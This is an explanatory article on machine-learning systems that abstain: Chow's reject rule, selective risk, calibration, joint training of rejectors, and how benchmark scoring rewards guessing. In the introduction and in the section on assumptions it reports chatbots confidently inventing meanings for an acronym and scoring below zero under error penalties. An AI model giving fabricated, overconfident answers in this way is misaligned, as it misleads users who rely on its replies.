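# Learning with abstention: AI systems that decline to answer, and the incentives against shipping them

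## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to abstain?

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It abstains when it withholds an answer because the answer is too likely to be wrong. For example, a chatbot might output "I don't know", or a program that reads X-rays might leave a film unlabelled. Researchers have studied abstention since at least 1970, mostly calling it "rejection" or "the reject option", and interest has grown again as machine-learning systems have spread.

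A language model that does not abstain can confidently present a plausible falsehood, usually called a hallucination. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not have the initials PGGB, and said it was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, though the letters do fit a real organisation, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots admitted ignorance or asked where the user had seen the letters. Someone who had used only one of them would have found little in the reply to suggest it was false.

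### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for abstention comes from work on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a program might label each X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture". A classifier usually also computes a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the label is correct. The program might label one X-ray "fracture" with confidence 0.97 and another with confidence 0.55, which is little better than a coin toss.

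That reading assumes the numbers are calibrated, meaning that confidence matches results. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. Of all the days for which she forecasts an 80% chance of rain, about 80% should be wet. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. For abstention, confidence must also rank the cases, with the likely errors at the bottom. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of a good confidence function.

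Given a usable confidence, the simplest way to abstain is to fix a threshold and answer only above it. The part of the system that makes this decision is the rejector. Suppose a hospital runs the X-ray program on 1,000 films. Without a rejector the program labels all of them and gets 100 wrong. With a rejector it labels 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 40 in 800, or 5%, where the error rate on all the films was 10%. In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, let $g(x)$ be 1 if the rejector lets case $x$ through and 0 if it does not, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

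$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}$$

where $Y$ is the true class and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the cases the system will meet.

Of the 200 films that the program declined to label, it would have labelled 60 wrongly and 140 correctly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, counts withholding a correct answer, known as over-abstention, as a mistake, just like giving a wrong one. A stricter threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but it may reduce coverage and cannot raise it. A program that labels nothing makes no errors, so a figure for selective risk means very little without the coverage. Whether avoiding 60 wrong labels justifies losing 140 right ones depends on how much worse a wrong label is than no label. The engineer C. K. Chow turned this trade-off into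 a rule in 1970.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can be at risk of error for two different reasons. The first is ambiguity, where the available evidence fits either class. A hairline fracture and a harmless shadow may look the same on a blurred X-ray. More training on blurred X-rays will not separate them, but a second X-ray from another angle might. Hendrickx and colleagues also count it as ambiguity when a classifier is too simple for its task, such as one that can only draw a straight line between two classes when the real boundary curves.

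Novelty means that the case is unlike anything in the training data. The survey's example is a classifier that assigns sleep stages to patients' recordings. Its developers had only adult recordings to train it on. It was right on 77.7% of adult data and 66.8% of data from children, whose recordings look different. When the developers added a rejector that checks how far a recording is from the training examples, the system withheld its output for most of the children. Nothing was wrong with the classifier when it was used on adults, and a clinic that did not know who was in the training set would have had no reason to distrust it.

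The distinction between ambiguity and novelty has a mathematical basis. Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is how much the true value varies among cases that look identical. Bias is the gap between the true value and what this type of model predicts on average, over all the training sets it might have had. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set. Hendrickx and colleagues assign high noise or high bias to ambiguity and high variance to novelty. For example, if a model is trained on recordings of adults, the label it gives a child's recording depends largely on which adults happened to be in the sample. Ambiguity and novelty therefore call for different checks. An ambiguous case typically sits near the boundary between classes, where confidence is low, but a novel case can be far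 from that boundary, so the rejector has to compare it with the training data instead.

Both reasons also apply, more loosely, to questions put to a language model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" settles it. The model could not have learned the answer to "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" because the novel is made up, but the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. Both reasons probably apply to PGGB to some extent, since the letters could stand for several things and any one expansion is likely to be rare in the models' training text.

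### Safety refusal is a different behaviour

Itai and colleagues also have another kind of pair, in which a model should decline to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock but help with one on drafting a weekly meal plan. The model may well be able to produce accurate lock-picking instructions, and a better-informed model should still decline. In a safety refusal like this, the system declines a request because its developers judge such requests harmful, regardless of whether it could answer accurately. OpenAI (2025) separates refusal from expressing uncertainty in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The document lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from errors and discusses refusal under harmful instructions.

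People confuse refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety because the user gets a polite no in both cases. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched questions of both kinds from shared templates such as "How can I find the phone number for", followed by a name. The model has no information to answer with if the name is made up, and it should not help if the name belongs to a real person whose number is private.

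Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety resemble each other inside the model as well as in wording, though the mechanisms are not interchangeable. Son and colleagues took six models and measured the average shift in internal activity between questions that a model declined and near-identical ones that it answered. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation). A detector fitted to the safety cases was right on 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases, but one fitted to the knowledge cases was right on only 58 to 63% of the safety cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 213 sets of questions were ones on which all six models had already behaved as intended, so these figures describe clear cases and may not hold for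 messier ones.

Researchers also disagree about which refusals count as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on language models, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, whether the reason lies in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test built from questions that have no definite answer, excludes refusals made for policy or safety reasons. A model that refused every lock-picking request would therefore be abstaining under the broad definition but not the narrow one. The narrow definition is more informative about false answers, since a model can be very strict about harm and still invent an expansion for the abbreviation PGGB.

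### Hedging, asking and deferring

Instead of abstaining, an unsure system can hedge by answering with a stated doubt, such as "I think" or "probably". The user still gets the best guess and can discount it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Yona and colleagues that users can trust a system with imperfect knowledge as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly. According to the same paper, however, models' hedges are often miscalibrated and do not reliably match the models' internal confidence. One remedy is to tie the words to numbers, as in the training method of *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), where "unlikely" corresponds to a confidence between 0.2 and 0.3.

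ChatGPT's reply about PGGB shows how little a vague hedge helps. It first warned that the letters "can stand for different things depending on context" and then presented an invented meaning as one of the most common. Studies also define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, while Wen and colleagues call a reply that both declines and answers "partial abstention". Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for the same replies.

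Asking for more information suits the case where the user has the missing piece. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who asks how much to give. The dose is 40 mg for an 8 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. The model can do the multiplication and lacks only the weight, so a flat "I don't know" would be a poor reply and a guess could be dangerous. The benchmark also counts clarifying questions as abstention, which is reasonable for its purpose, since they avoid a definite answer just as "I don't know" does. The two replies leave the user in quite different positions, however, because the dog owner can settle the dose with one more message, whereas nobody can tell the model who wrote *Starlight Reverie*.

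Deferral is abstention that hands the case to a named person or another system. In the X-ray example, the 200 unlabelled films would go to a radiologist. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat this as a separate problem from plain abstention, because every case now gets an answer and whoever handles the deferred cases can also be wrong. The designers have to count the expert's errors together with the program's, and the expert's time costs money even when the expert is right. A rejector for deferral should therefore send over the films on which the radiologist is more likely to be right than the program. These may not be the films on which the program is least confident, since some of those may be just as hard for the radiologist.

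### How developers make a language model

A classifier typically produces a confidence with each label. Developers build chatbots to produce text, so a chatbot has to use that text either to give an answer or to admit that it has none.

They start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much as autocomplete does on a phone. (Strictly speaking it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability that the model gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one given the words before it. For "the dog barked" that comes to

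$$P(\text{the}) \times P(\text{dog} \mid \text{the}) \times P(\text{barked} \mid \text{the dog}).$$

These are probabilities that a text would continue in a certain way, not that the text is true.

A pretrained model can continue a document but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers usually fine-tune it on sample exchanges so that it follows instructions, then train it towards the kinds of replies people prefer when they compare alternatives. More recently, they have added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, often in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward when its answer is correct.

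### Whether it works and whether it pays

Much of the research on abstention is about whether a system can withhold the answers it would get wrong without withholding many that it would get right. A system that does this well will not necessarily benefit whoever ships it. In the hospital example, the X-ray program returns 760 correct labels with its rejector and 900 without it. A buyer who compares products by the number of correct labels will pick the version that never abstains, which also makes 60 more errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are compared in a similar way, because most of the tests developers use give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. On their account, hallucination persists partly because of how people measure the models, and better modelling alone will not remove it.

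## When is declining better than answering?

In the hospital example, the rejector avoided 60 wrong labels and lost 140 right ones. That is a good trade if a wrong label does more than 140/60, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right label does good. But this only compares labelling every film with using that particular rejector. To find the best threshold for declining, the hospital has to weigh the expected harm of a wrong label against the expected good of a right one for each film.

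C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when machines that read printed characters should decline to answer. Chow first published the rule in 1957, while at the Burroughs Corporation, and analysed the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections in a better-known 1970 paper from IBM. Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and a rejection costs $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1. For a case $x$, the classifier has a probability $P(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$. If it outputs the label $y$, it will be wrong with probability $1 - P(y \mid x)$, and since an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost. The cheapest label to output is therefore the most probable one. Write $m(x)$ for its probability. The system then has two options:

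$$\text{expected cost of answering} = 1 - m(x), \qquad \text{cost of rejecting} = d.$$

Rejecting is cheaper when $d < 1 - m(x)$, which rearranges to

$$m(x) < 1 - d.$$

The total loss is the sum of the losses on each case, so a system that always chooses the option with the lower expected loss also has the lowest expected total.

If a wrong label costs the hospital £400 and a radiologist's reading costs £100, then $d$ is 0.25, and the program should reject any film on which its top probability is below 0.75. On a film with a top probability of 0.55, answering has an expected cost of £180, £80 more than rejecting. At 0.97, the expected cost of answering is £12.

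With $n$ classes, the rule never rejects anything once the penalty for rejecting, $d$, exceeds $1 - 1/n$, because the highest class probability is always at least $1/n$. This limit is 0.5 for two classes, where a random guess is right half the time, and 0.9 for a machine that reads the ten digits.

With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers only when the risk of error is at most a quarter. Most of the cases it answers are safer than that, so the share of wrong answers should be less than a quarter. Chow proved that the error rate cannot exceed $d$, and in practice it is often well below $d$.

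### The same rule in points

Researchers who test language models usually think in points rather than costs. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$, the error penalty. If the probability of being correct is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1 - p).$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when $p(1 + L) > L$, or

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

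An error penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess, because a guess can gain a point with no risk of losing one.

This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1 + L$, so the relative cost of rejection is $d = 1/(1+L)$, and $1 - d$ is again $L/(1+L)$. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank 0.75, a student should write something down only when more than 75% sure of it. An earlier version of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), starts from the threshold and works out the penalty, $L = t/(1-t)$. (It lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as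 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3.)

The hard part is choosing the penalty $L$. OpenAI's guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the confidence threshold could be 0.01 or 0.99. There is also no reason to expect one penalty to suit every question. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty were 1 for the acronym and 99 for the lift, a model should answer the first question only when it is at least 50% sure and the second only when it is at least 99% sure.

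### Ten cases

Suppose a system has ten cases, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. If the confidences are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of correct answers. Answering everything should give 7.96 correct answers and 2.04 errors, an error rate of 20.4%.

With an error penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the system should abstain on the last four cases, which reduces its coverage to 60%. The six cases it answers yield an expected 5.46 correct answers and 0.54 errors, so its selective risk is 0.54/6, or 9%. Its expected score is 5.46 − 3 × 0.54 = 3.84, compared with 7.96 − 3 × 2.04 = 1.84 for answering everything. The four abstentions give up 2.5 expected correct answers and avoid 1.5 expected errors, which raises the expected score at this penalty but would lower it if the penalty were 1.

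The same arithmetic works for every possible stopping point:

| Coverage | Lowest confidence answered | Expected errors | Selective risk | Expected score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 2.0% | 1.84 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 3.0% | 2.64 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 4.8% | 3.24 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 6.8% | 3.64 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 9.0% | 3.84 |
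| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 12.0% | 3.64 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 1.19 | 14.9% | 3.24 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.59 | 17.7% | 2.64 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 2.04 | 20.4% | 1.84 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which here rises from 1% at the lowest coverage to 20.4% when the system answers all ten cases. The curve depends on the system and its cases, and the penalty determines only which point on it is best. At a penalty of 1, every confidence is above the threshold, so the best choice is to answer all ten. At a penalty of 9, the case with confidence 0.90 is exactly at the threshold, and the expected score is 2.1 points whether or not the system answers it. Answering all ten would give an expected score of −10.4.

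Each further abstention removes less expected error as coverage falls. The first case the system declines has a 0.55 chance of being answered correctly, so declining it removes 0.45 of an expected error. When only two cases are left, declining another removes only 0.03 of an expected error and almost certainly loses a correct answer. Chow's 1970 paper shows the general result that, when the error rate is plotted against the rejection rate, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection cost $d$ at which it would be right to stop there.

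Every figure in the table comes from the confidences, so nobody had to check any answers to fill it in. Chow thought this would be useful in practice, because finding a reading machine's errors took human inspection, while the machine could count its own rejections. The method only works if the probabilities are right, so Chow also suggested measuring the real curve and comparing it with the predicted one, as a quick check on whether the assumptions behind a system match the data.

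### If nobody can name a price

A hospital may not know $d$. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the example of costs in different physical units. The harm from a missed fracture and a radiologist's hours are costs of this kind. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on two-class classifiers, also describes the need to know the costs as a shortcoming of existing methods. A manager might find it easier to say that at most 9% of the labels may be wrong, or that the radiologists can read at most 40% of the films.

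In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (2005), Pietraszek presented these options as separate problems and named them "cost-based", "bounded-improvement" and "bounded-abstention". In the table, as before, $g$ stands for answering, $\ell$ for error, $\phi$ for coverage and $R$ for selective risk.

| What someone specifies | What the system should do | Ten-case example |
|---|---|---|
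| A price $d$ on rejection | Minimise $\mathbb{E}[\ell g + d(1-g)]$ | $d$ = 0.25: answer six |
| A cap $\lambda$ on error | Maximise $\phi$ while $R \le \lambda$ | $\lambda$ = 9%: answer six |
| A floor $\omega$ on coverage | Minimise $R$ while $\phi \ge \omega$ | $\omega$ = 60%: answer six |

Franc and colleagues proved that all three problems have the same kind of solution. The system picks the label with the lowest expected loss, then answers only if the risk of error is below some threshold. If a system answers a case with a 30% risk of error and abstains on an equally common one with a 20% risk, swapping the two would reduce errors without changing coverage, so the original choice cannot be the best for any of the three problems. The best system therefore answers the safest cases first and stops at some level of risk. Chow had already shown in 1957 that this rule makes the fewest errors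 for a given abstention rate. The newer proof also covers the cap on error and allows some errors to be worse than others.

Under a cap on selective risk, the optimal system may have to choose at random whether to answer cases at the threshold. Suppose the ten confidences stand for ten equally common kinds of film and the hospital sets the cap at 10%. Answering six kinds gives a selective risk of 9%, which is below the cap, and answering seven gives 12%, which is above it. The optimal system answers the seventh kind at random 30% of the time, which brings coverage to 63% and the risk to exactly 10%. If rejection carries a penalty instead, randomizing is never necessary, because answering and abstaining have the same expected loss at the threshold. Randomizing also hardly matters when almost no two cases have the same confidence.

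A hospital that cannot put a number on the error penalty can instead cap the error rate or set a minimum coverage, and still use the optimal rule. Either choice, however, implies a penalty. Answering cases at 0.80 confidence and declining those at 0.70 makes sense only if the penalty is between about 2.3 and 4, so a manager who chose 60% coverage because of staffing can ask whether a wrong label really is that bad.

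A cap or a floor also requires less accurate confidence scores than a price does. Franc and colleagues show that the system only needs a score that ranks the cases correctly by risk, and Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar point about rejectors in general. The ranking is enough for a floor on coverage, since the hospital can sort the films and send the riskiest 40% to a radiologist. A cap also requires a sample of films with confirmed diagnoses, to find where the errors reach the limit. A price requires knowing which score corresponds to a real 75% chance of being right.

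Researchers often compare rankings by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. For the ten cases, the area is 9.1%, and ranking them at random would give 20.4%. The average includes levels of coverage that nobody would choose, so a system with a smaller area may still have a higher selective risk at 60% coverage.

The three approaches give different results when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the three easiest kinds of film no longer arrive. With an error penalty of 3, the threshold stays at 0.75, and the system answers three of the seven remaining kinds, with a selective risk of 15%. With a 9% cap on selective risk, it answers nothing, because even the safest remaining kind has a 10% risk. With a 60% floor on coverage, it answers four kinds and occasionally a fifth, at a risk of nearly 20%. The right response depends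 on why the hospital set the limit.

### When the assumptions fail

The simple threshold treats all errors as equally bad. Chow's 1957 paper had already given each error its own weight, because misreading a 4 as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a 9. The general rule is to calculate the expected loss for each label and reject if the smallest is greater than $d$. With two classes, this produces two thresholds. Let $p$ be the probability of a fracture, and let $d$, the loss from rejecting, be 0.25. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1, the program abstains when $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. If a missed fracture has a loss of 5 and a false alarm still has a loss of 1, it abstains when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.75. It then needs a probability of at least 95% to label a film "no fracture", but still only 75% to label it "fracture".

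The cost of abstaining may vary too. A rejected film waits for a radiologist, and the delay matters more if the bone is broken. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this situation. When both errors cost 1, rejecting a healthy patient costs $d_0$ and rejecting one with a fracture costs $d_1$, the program should abstain when

$$\frac{d_0}{1 + d_0 - d_1} < p < 1 - \frac{d_1}{1 - d_0 + d_1}.$$

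With $d_0$ at 0.25 and $d_1$ at 0.40, that range is about 0.29 to 0.65. Abstaining now carries a higher penalty for some patients, so the program should abstain less often.

For a chatbot, the equivalent loss is a user who gets nothing from "I don't know" and leaves. If each abstention loses $a$ points instead of scoring 0, the threshold becomes $(L - a)/(1 + L)$. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, losing one point per abstention lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. In the ten-case example, abstaining on four cases would then score −0.16, while answering everything would still score 1.84. A company may count a customer's departure as a loss when the customer does not, and so prefer a lower threshold than the customer would.

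The most troublesome assumption is that the probabilities are known. Real systems have to estimate them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. Suppose the system with ten cases is overconfident by 0.10 on every case, so that it is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.80. At a penalty of 3, answering still requires a true probability of 0.75, which now corresponds to a stated confidence of 0.85. If the system keeps its threshold at 0.75, it answers six cases with a selective risk of 19%, more than double the 9% implied by its confidences, and its expected score is 1.44 points. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increases the expected score to 1.64.

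A single correction is not enough if the program is overconfident about one class and accurate about another. The program might need a stated confidence of 0.85 to answer "fracture" but only 0.75 to answer "no fracture", so the paper from 2000 proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Language models can be much further off. Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A system that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed Chow's rule would have an expected score of at least zero, because it would abstain from every question where answering had a negative expected score.

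## How is a classifier trained to abstain, and where does it fail?

Chow's rule requires knowing the probability of each label, but a developer has only a finite set of labelled examples and a model fitted to them, and has to build the rejector from those. The simplest way is to train an ordinary classifier and then decide which of its answers to withhold. Other designs train the classifier and the rejector together, in the hope that a classifier that doesn't have to answer every case will do better on the ones it does answer.

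### Putting a threshold on a trained network

Most of this work uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a computer changes the weights little by little to reduce a penalty for errors, the loss. A network that classifies images computes a score $z_j$ for each class $j$, and a last step called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

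$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A network's largest softmax output, called the softmax response, is the usual measure of its confidence. It is often a poor estimate of the chance that the network's answer is right, even though it looks like a probability.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to set a threshold without relying on that estimate. Their procedure needs a score that ranks the cases and a sample of $m$ labelled cases that the network did not train on. The user chooses a target selective risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of missing it. The procedure then runs as follows:

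1. Sort the sample by confidence.
2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the $n$ cases at or above it and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Work out an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk, which is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases would be very unlikely.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, so as to answer more cases. If not, try a higher one.
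5. Keep halving the range until one threshold is left.

The bound in step 3 is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ errors if the true rate is $b$. The right side is $\delta$ divided by the number of thresholds the search tries, because each try is another chance for a bad threshold to look good by luck. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 films with confirmed diagnoses, so the search makes 13 tries, and sets $\delta$ at 0.001. At one threshold the program labels 4,000 films and gets 20 wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the bound is about 1.1%, so a target of 1% requires a higher threshold.

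Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. Their network got 6.5% of the images wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred categories, the network answered only 21% of the images with a target of 2%.

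The reported bounds look too tight, however. For the 1% target, the chosen threshold accepted about 3,911 of the 5,000 images in the sample, and the network was wrong on about 31 of them. With $\delta$ at 0.001, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, rather than the reported 0.99%. The error measured on the test images does not depend on the formula, so the thresholds did work in this experiment.

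Even when the arithmetic is right, the guarantee applies to the average over all the cases the system answers, not to any single film, and it holds only if future cases come from the same source as the sample. It holds for any confidence score, but a score that ranks cases badly will leave the system with low coverage, or with no threshold that meets the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, this score had an error rate above 20% at 60% coverage, while the softmax response, which needs only one run, had about 10%.

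### Training the classifier and the rejector together

A confidence threshold can't filter out mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives an example with a single measurement. The classifier labels a case positive if the measurement is above a cut-off $\theta$ and negative if it is below, and its confidence is the distance from $\theta$. Suppose the classifier is reliable near $\theta$, but positive and negative cases are mixed together below a second point $\eta$, which is far below $\theta$. The system should reject everything below $\eta$. A confidence threshold instead first rejects the cases nearest to $\theta$, which the classifier gets right, and answers the mixed cases with the greatest confidence.

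Chow's rule would handle this example if the system had the true probabilities, since these would be close to one half in the mixed region. The trouble is that a classifier with a single cut-off cannot represent such a region. Cortes and colleagues therefore let the rejector be a function of its own. The sign of a score $h(x)$ gives the label, and the system rejects the case if a second score $r(x)$ is zero or less. With $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ for the true class, the loss on a case is

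$$L = \mathbf{1}[y\,h(x) \le 0]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x) > 0] + d\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) \le 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The costs are the same as in Chow's rule.

A computer cannot easily minimise this loss. It jumps between 0, $d$ and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a slight change to $h$ or $r$ usually leaves the total unchanged and gives no hint about which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a substitute that is never below the real loss and changes gradually. Cortes and colleagues chose surrogates that are also convex, which means bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest value. One of them is

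$$L_{\text{MH}} = \max\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\;\; d\Big(1 - \frac{r(x)}{1-2d}\Big),\;\; 0\right).$$

The constants keep the loss for rejecting in proportion to the loss for an error. When $d = 0.25$ and the system answers, the best scores are $r = 0.5$ and $h = \pm 2.5$, which give a loss of 0 for a right label and 2.5 for a wrong one. When it rejects, the best scores are $r = -0.75$ and $h = 0$, which give a loss of 0.625. The loss for rejecting is still a quarter of the loss for an error, so the functions that minimise the average surrogate loss make the same decisions as Chow's rule. However, the proof applies to minimisation over all possible functions, and a real program searches only a limited family of them.

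The experiments used seven small public data sets, with a penalty of 0.25 for each rejection. Separate rejectors had a lower average loss on six of the seven than an older method that rejects cases near the classifier's boundary, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the *skin* data, the older method rejected 9% of cases and got 13.5% of the rest wrong, while the new one rejected 5% and got 3% of the rest wrong. On the *liver* data, however, the new method rejected 98% of cases, and its loss of 0.248 was hardly better than the 0.25 from rejecting everything.

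Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, took the idea of joint training to deep networks. They compare it to an exam in which students must answer five questions out of ten and can choose which topics to study. SelectiveNet has a shared body that processes the image and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head chooses a label. The selection head computes a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if this is above 0.5. The auxiliary head also labels images, but only during training. The developer sets a target coverage $c$, and training minimises

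$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\hat{R} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat{\phi})^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{R}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the training images that the network accepts, $\hat{\phi}$ is its coverage of them and $\hat{R}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary head's loss on all of them. The squared term, with $\lambda$ set to 32, makes it expensive to fall short of the target coverage. Without it, the network could reduce its loss by declining nearly everything. The auxiliary head makes the body learn from every image. Otherwise the network would settle on some subset early in training, before it had learned which features of an image are useful, and this would often be the wrong subset.

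### Why a plain threshold is hard to beat

SelectiveNet did better than a threshold on the softmax response in most of its tests, though the gains were small in absolute terms. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, its selective risk was 0.86%, against 1.05% for the threshold, or about 69 errors instead of 84 on 8,000 answered images. The largest gain was on photographs of cats and dogs, where its risk was 0.35% against 0.68% at the same coverage. On pictures of house numbers at 95% coverage, there was no real difference.

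It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training for a particular coverage, which was the point of the design. When Geifman and El-Yaniv adjusted the threshold of a network trained for 90% coverage so that it answered 80%, its selective risk was 0.79%. The network trained for 80% did no better, at 0.86%. The networks also missed their coverage targets without threshold adjustment. One trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images. A plain threshold set on the training images did worse, answering only 64%, presumably because networks tend to be more confident about images they have already seen. Setting either threshold on fresh images fixes the problem, and those images don't need labels because coverage is only a count of answers.

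Later comparisons have found less benefit from elaborate methods. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods. In one set of its results, the plain softmax threshold had the lowest error of all at 90% coverage, 10.3% against 11.4% for SelectiveNet. At 85% coverage, SelectiveNet had the lower error of the two, 8.1% against 9.2%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

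Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, offer an explanation. They compare each system with an ideal rejector that withholds wrong answers first. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all cases, then at coverage $c$ the ideal accuracy is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

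The hospital's program is right on 90% of films, so at 80% coverage an ideal rejector would let through no errors. The real one let through 5%. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the gap and trace it to five sources: ambiguity in the cases, a classifier too weak for its task, a confidence score that ranks cases in the wrong order, chance variation in a finite sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

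No rejector can remove the part of the gap between actual and ideal selective risk that comes from ambiguity. The ten cases in the table on Chow's rule had accurate confidences in the right order, yet at 60% coverage the selective risk was 9%, while the ideal was zero. A developer might spend months improving the rejector to close that 9-point gap, when only better evidence could close it.

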